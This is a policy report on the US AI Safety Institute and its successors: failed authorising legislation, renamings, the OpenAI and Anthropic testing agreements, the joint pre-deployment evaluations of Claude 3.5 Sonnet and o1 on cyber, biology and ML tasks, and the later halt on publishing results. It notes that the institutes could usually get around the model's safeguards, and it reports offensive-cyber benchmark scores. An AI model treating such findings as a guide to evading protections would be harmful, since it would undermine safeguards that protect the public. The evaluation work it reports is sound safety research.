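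The House had its own bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which differed from the Senate bill even on who would set up the new body. The House bill gave the task to the Commerce under secretary who runs NIST. Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) pointed out that the Senate bill gave it to "the Director" without saying which one, and elsewhere used that word for the head of the National Science Foundation. That ambiguity would have been easy to fix, but the political opposition was a harder problem.

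Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, led the opposition. At the July meeting he said that the Senate bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute", according to MeriTalk. He also criticised the executive order for having NIST guide the development of standards "by which to regulate AI". The bill's standards were voluntary, but the executive order had tied NIST's voluntary guidance to compulsory reporting, so the link Cruz drew between standards and regulation had some basis. His concern applied more to the reporting scheme than to the institute, though, and Congress could have authorized the institute without that scheme.

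After Trump won the election in November 2024, supporters tried to pass a version of the bill before the new Congress met. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* found that Republicans were the most optimistic about its chances. One possible route was the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported that the final text, released in early December, had few AI provisions, and that a wider AI package the leaders of the two chambers had been negotiating did not materialise.

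The bill was "broadly bipartisan and backed by industry", according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024), but Cruz and a few other Republican senators kept it and similar measures out of the bills that Congress had to pass. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Cruz then became chair of the Commerce Committee, which would have to consider any new version in the Senate.

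### What the next administration changed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 when he returned to office in January 2025. The institute survived, but it lost the list of tasks and deadlines that had justified much of its work. It also lost its leaders. Locascio had left NIST at the start of the year to run a private standards organisation, and Kelly, the institute's first director, announced her departure in early February.

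Later that month, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 NIST employees, about one in seven. The cuts targeted people on probation, typically in their first year. Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. He wrongly thought the institute was "effectively done for", but he did note that Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing and favoured setting standards with a light touch.

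Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure. But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found CAISI's primary role "more or less the same", as it would still evaluate models, write security guidance, help develop voluntary standards and make voluntary agreements with companies.

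In April 2026 the administration hired a new CAISI director and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A department official indicated that Fall's appointment had always been interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

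By October the body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. That month the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISSI. A White House official told The Information that there had been problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

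In November, the Associated Press gave a slightly different account, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously. They said CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both reports describe a change in the same direction but differ on how far it had gone, and the word "informally" makes it hard to say who was in charge. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money.

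Supporters of the institute can reasonably take its survival as good news. When Lutnick renamed it, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement that continuing its core mission "reflects bipartisan support" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carson's group had lobbied for NIST's AI funding, so he had an interest in saying so. But Lutnick could easily have closed the institute in early 2025, when it had no director, no executive order behind it and no law protecting it. He kept it and most of its functions. OpenAI later asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

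The other reading is that the changes show how insecure the institute's position was, and the events of 2026 fit this reading better. Bipartisan support kept the institute open but did not secure a larger budget or a permanent director. An authorization would have given the institute duties that a secretary could not rewrite in a press release, and made it harder to move its staff under the White House without explaining the arrangement to Congress. It would not have prevented all of the turnover, since administrations can fire the heads of many bodies that Congress has established.

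## What the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic produced

No law required AI companies to show the institute their models, so it could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Before Biden left office, it published the results of two tests under these agreements, both with its British counterpart. By mid-2026 the US institute's successor had agreements with more companies and had completed dozens of evaluations, but White House officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing the results.

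### The two memoranda

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed their own memorandum of understanding with the institute. The main public account is NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, which summarises the memoranda but does not attach them.

The main provision "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. The memoranda also provide for joint research on evaluating models' capabilities and risks, and on reducing those risks. The institute planned to work closely with the British institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, but NIST did not say that the memoranda required this feedback.

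NIST did not define a "major" model, or say how long before a release the institute would get access or how deeply it could test. The unpublished text may be more specific, but the institutes' later reports mention only "a limited period" of access. The announcement does not allow the institute to delay a release or oblige a company to act on its feedback, and since NIST is not a regulator, the full text probably does not either. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Still, access before release was more than Raimondo had promised at Bletchley.

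Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Jackson that the institute's "wide expertise" would help the company test its models rigorously before widespread deployment. Anthropic had already let the British institute test the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release earlier in the year. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, hoped the work would offer a framework for the rest of the world.

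OpenAI also had a political reason. On the day of the announcement, California's legislature gave final approval to SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models that carried penalties. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all written to lawmakers with concerns about it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the federal agreement, posting that it was "important that this happens at the national level", which Jackson read as a dig at the bill. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) also discussed the agreements alongside the bill. The matching dates prove little, since the memoranda must have taken time to negotiate, but Altman's post is good evidence that OpenAI preferred voluntary federal testing to a state law. Clark's comments do not mention the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later.

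### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first model tested was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The US and UK institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published them on 19 November. These were the first results the institutes had shared jointly, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024).

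The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes ran separate tests and compared the model with the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. In many of the tests the model worked as an agent. The testers' software gave it a task and some tools, then repeatedly ran the command it proposed in an isolated computer environment and showed it the result, until the model finished or reached a limit.

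For cybersecurity, the American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. The institute allowed ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The British institute used 47 challenges, including 32 it had developed privately, which the model was less likely to have seen in training. Its experts rated the challenges by the skill required. The levels included "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer who knows little about security, and "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

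The biology test had 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The model did worse than human experts on laboratory protocols, DNA cloning and reading scientific figures, and about as well as they did on reading tables. With access to analysis software, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Only the American institute published its biology results.

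To test the model's ability to develop AI, the American institute gave it nine machine learning tasks, such as training a system to identify marine wildlife in undersea photographs. The model had five attempts at each task, with up to 60 messages per attempt, and most attempts took less than four hours. The British institute tested software engineering and general reasoning.

Both institutes also found that they could usually get around the safeguards in the version they tested. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes this result as consistent with earlier research on other AI systems.

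### The test of o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. The institutes had again shared their findings with the company before the release, and they published them on 18 December. This second report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers the same areas as the first except safeguards, and adds the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the comparison models.

The American institute had more help this time. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assisted with the cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security assisted with the biology tests. The government had announced its national security taskforce only a month earlier, so this is early evidence that the agencies were cooperating in practice.

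The institutes found o1 roughly level with the comparison models, except in cryptography. On Cybench it solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. In biology it did worse than human experts in four of the five categories and about as well as them in the fifth, tables.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
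|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 Cybench challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: cyber, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: machine learning tasks | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

On the machine learning score, 0 percent means no improvement on the starting model and 100 percent means the best human result. One summary line in the o1 report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46 percent, but the report's results section and NIST's summary give 36 percent.

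The o1 results probably understate the model's abilities. The early version that OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools and formatting its output, and the institutes had to adapt their software to help it recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests. The version they tested also lacked some of the protections planned for the public version.

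These scores are now of historical interest. Epoch AI's *o1* ranks the model first of 86 at its release but 124th of the 248 models Epoch had tracked by mid-2026.

### What a short test can show

A model that completes a task in a test can do that task, at least under those conditions. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because better tools or more attempts might have led to success. In the US AISI and UK AISI report on Sonnet, for example, analysis software significantly improved the model's answers about biological sequences. A higher message limit helped less on Cybench, where the US AISI found that cutting the limit from 100 messages to 50 would have lowered Sonnet's success rate by less than one percentage point.

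The institutes' methods also affected the scores. When they retested the upgraded Sonnet as a comparison model for o1, its machine learning score fell from 57 percent to 49 percent after the American institute changed the limits on attempts, messages and time. Its score on the British apprentice-level challenges rose from 36 percent to 46 percent. The model's abilities had not changed in the month between tests, so differences of this size between two models are weak evidence that one is more capable. Chance also affected the results, as the Cybench scores had a standard error of about eight percentage points. The finding about o1 and cryptography is somewhat firmer than the totals suggest, because o1 solved everything the other models did and more.

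A short test is most useful for detecting a large jump in ability over existing models, which would mean a high marginal risk. By this standard, neither result was alarming. No model in either test solved any of the 16 Cybench challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

But the tests covered only part of what might matter. The biology questions were about ordinary research and did not test knowledge of weapons. The British institute did not test social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving access, and said it did not have time to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. The institutes also spent much less on each task than a person would cost, and a determined attacker might spend more. Both reports state that their results do not indicate whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release".

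Neither result is known to have changed or delayed a release. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint test as part of the company's work with external experts. OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024) sets out the company's own rule that it could release only models it rated "medium" risk or lower once protections were in place. The companies made the decision to release, though they may have made changes privately after hearing the institutes' findings.

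### More companies and a new executive order

The arrangement continued after the change of administration and expanded to more companies. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI, as the institute was then called, had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the new administration's priorities. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

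CAISI's access also seems to have improved. Developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards, which makes the models' capabilities easier to measure, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments. NIST said the agreements supported "voluntary product improvements" but gave no examples, so it is hard to tell how much the 40 evaluations achieved.

Trump then gave the central role in cyber testing to other agencies. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order requires the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that crosses a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the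 developer releases the model to "trusted partners", which can include operators of critical infrastructure.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the order with a May draft, which allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The final version also added the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI, to the officials consulted. Even 30 days is more definite than anything NIST announced in 2024, but companies still take part voluntarily. The order disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

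The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called this the administration's "first direct engagement" with testing frontier models before deployment, but CAISI had already been doing such tests for the same administration. Some officials reportedly complained that Trump had given CAISI's work to a new group.

The government may also have gone beyond voluntary measures that month. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the government restricted access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in mid-June. That would be a much stronger step than anything in the company agreements. It is unclear what the legal basis was or whether a CAISI evaluation played any part.

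### The order to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Cairncross, the national cyber director, was reportedly one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government.

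The reported reason was a growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because a detailed report on what an unreleased model can attack might help criminals choose their tools, and companies might be less willing to hand over models that lack safeguards if the results could become public.

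Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI had been valuable for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. It had also reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped businesses avoid them. He supported the administration's security aims and the NSA's involvement, and asked only that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible".

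Budd has the better argument against a general halt to publication, because the government can keep dangerous details secret without withholding everything. The institutes had already done this in 2024, when the British institute withheld its biology results and published the rest. The security case for withholding is stronger for detailed findings about unreleased models, but Budd's letter does not require the government to publish those.

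CAISI did publish one more model assessment, more than a month after the reported halt. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which appeared on 17 July, covers a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST gave no reason for the exception. The most likely explanation is that Z.ai had released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. According to the assessment, the testers ran the model on their own cloud servers, so they needed no agreement with Z.ai and had no confidential access to protect. The main finding also suited the administration, since CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but behind the best American models.

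However, security concerns alone do not explain what officials halted and what they allowed. CAISI's assessment includes hacking scores for American models, including Mythos Preview, which belongs to the model family that reportedly caused the concern. On a test of building working attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent. Either the halt did not cover such comparisons or someone approved an exception.

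The new testing framework has been even less open. The administration finished it by its 1 August deadline, but a White House official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies left out of the government's briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. In September the advocacy group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus 2026) described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

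Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that security-cleared, federally funded research centres review the assessments. This would keep most of the secrecy and give someone else a chance to catch errors.

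In November 2026 the Associated Press, carried by ABC News, reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, a claim that is slightly too broad given the July assessment. Later that month CAISSI asked for public comments on a draft about measuring how much AI improves what people can do, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" stands for super intelligence). On its website, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI still lists voluntary agreements with developers among its tasks and says it will lead the government's unclassified evaluations of national security risks.
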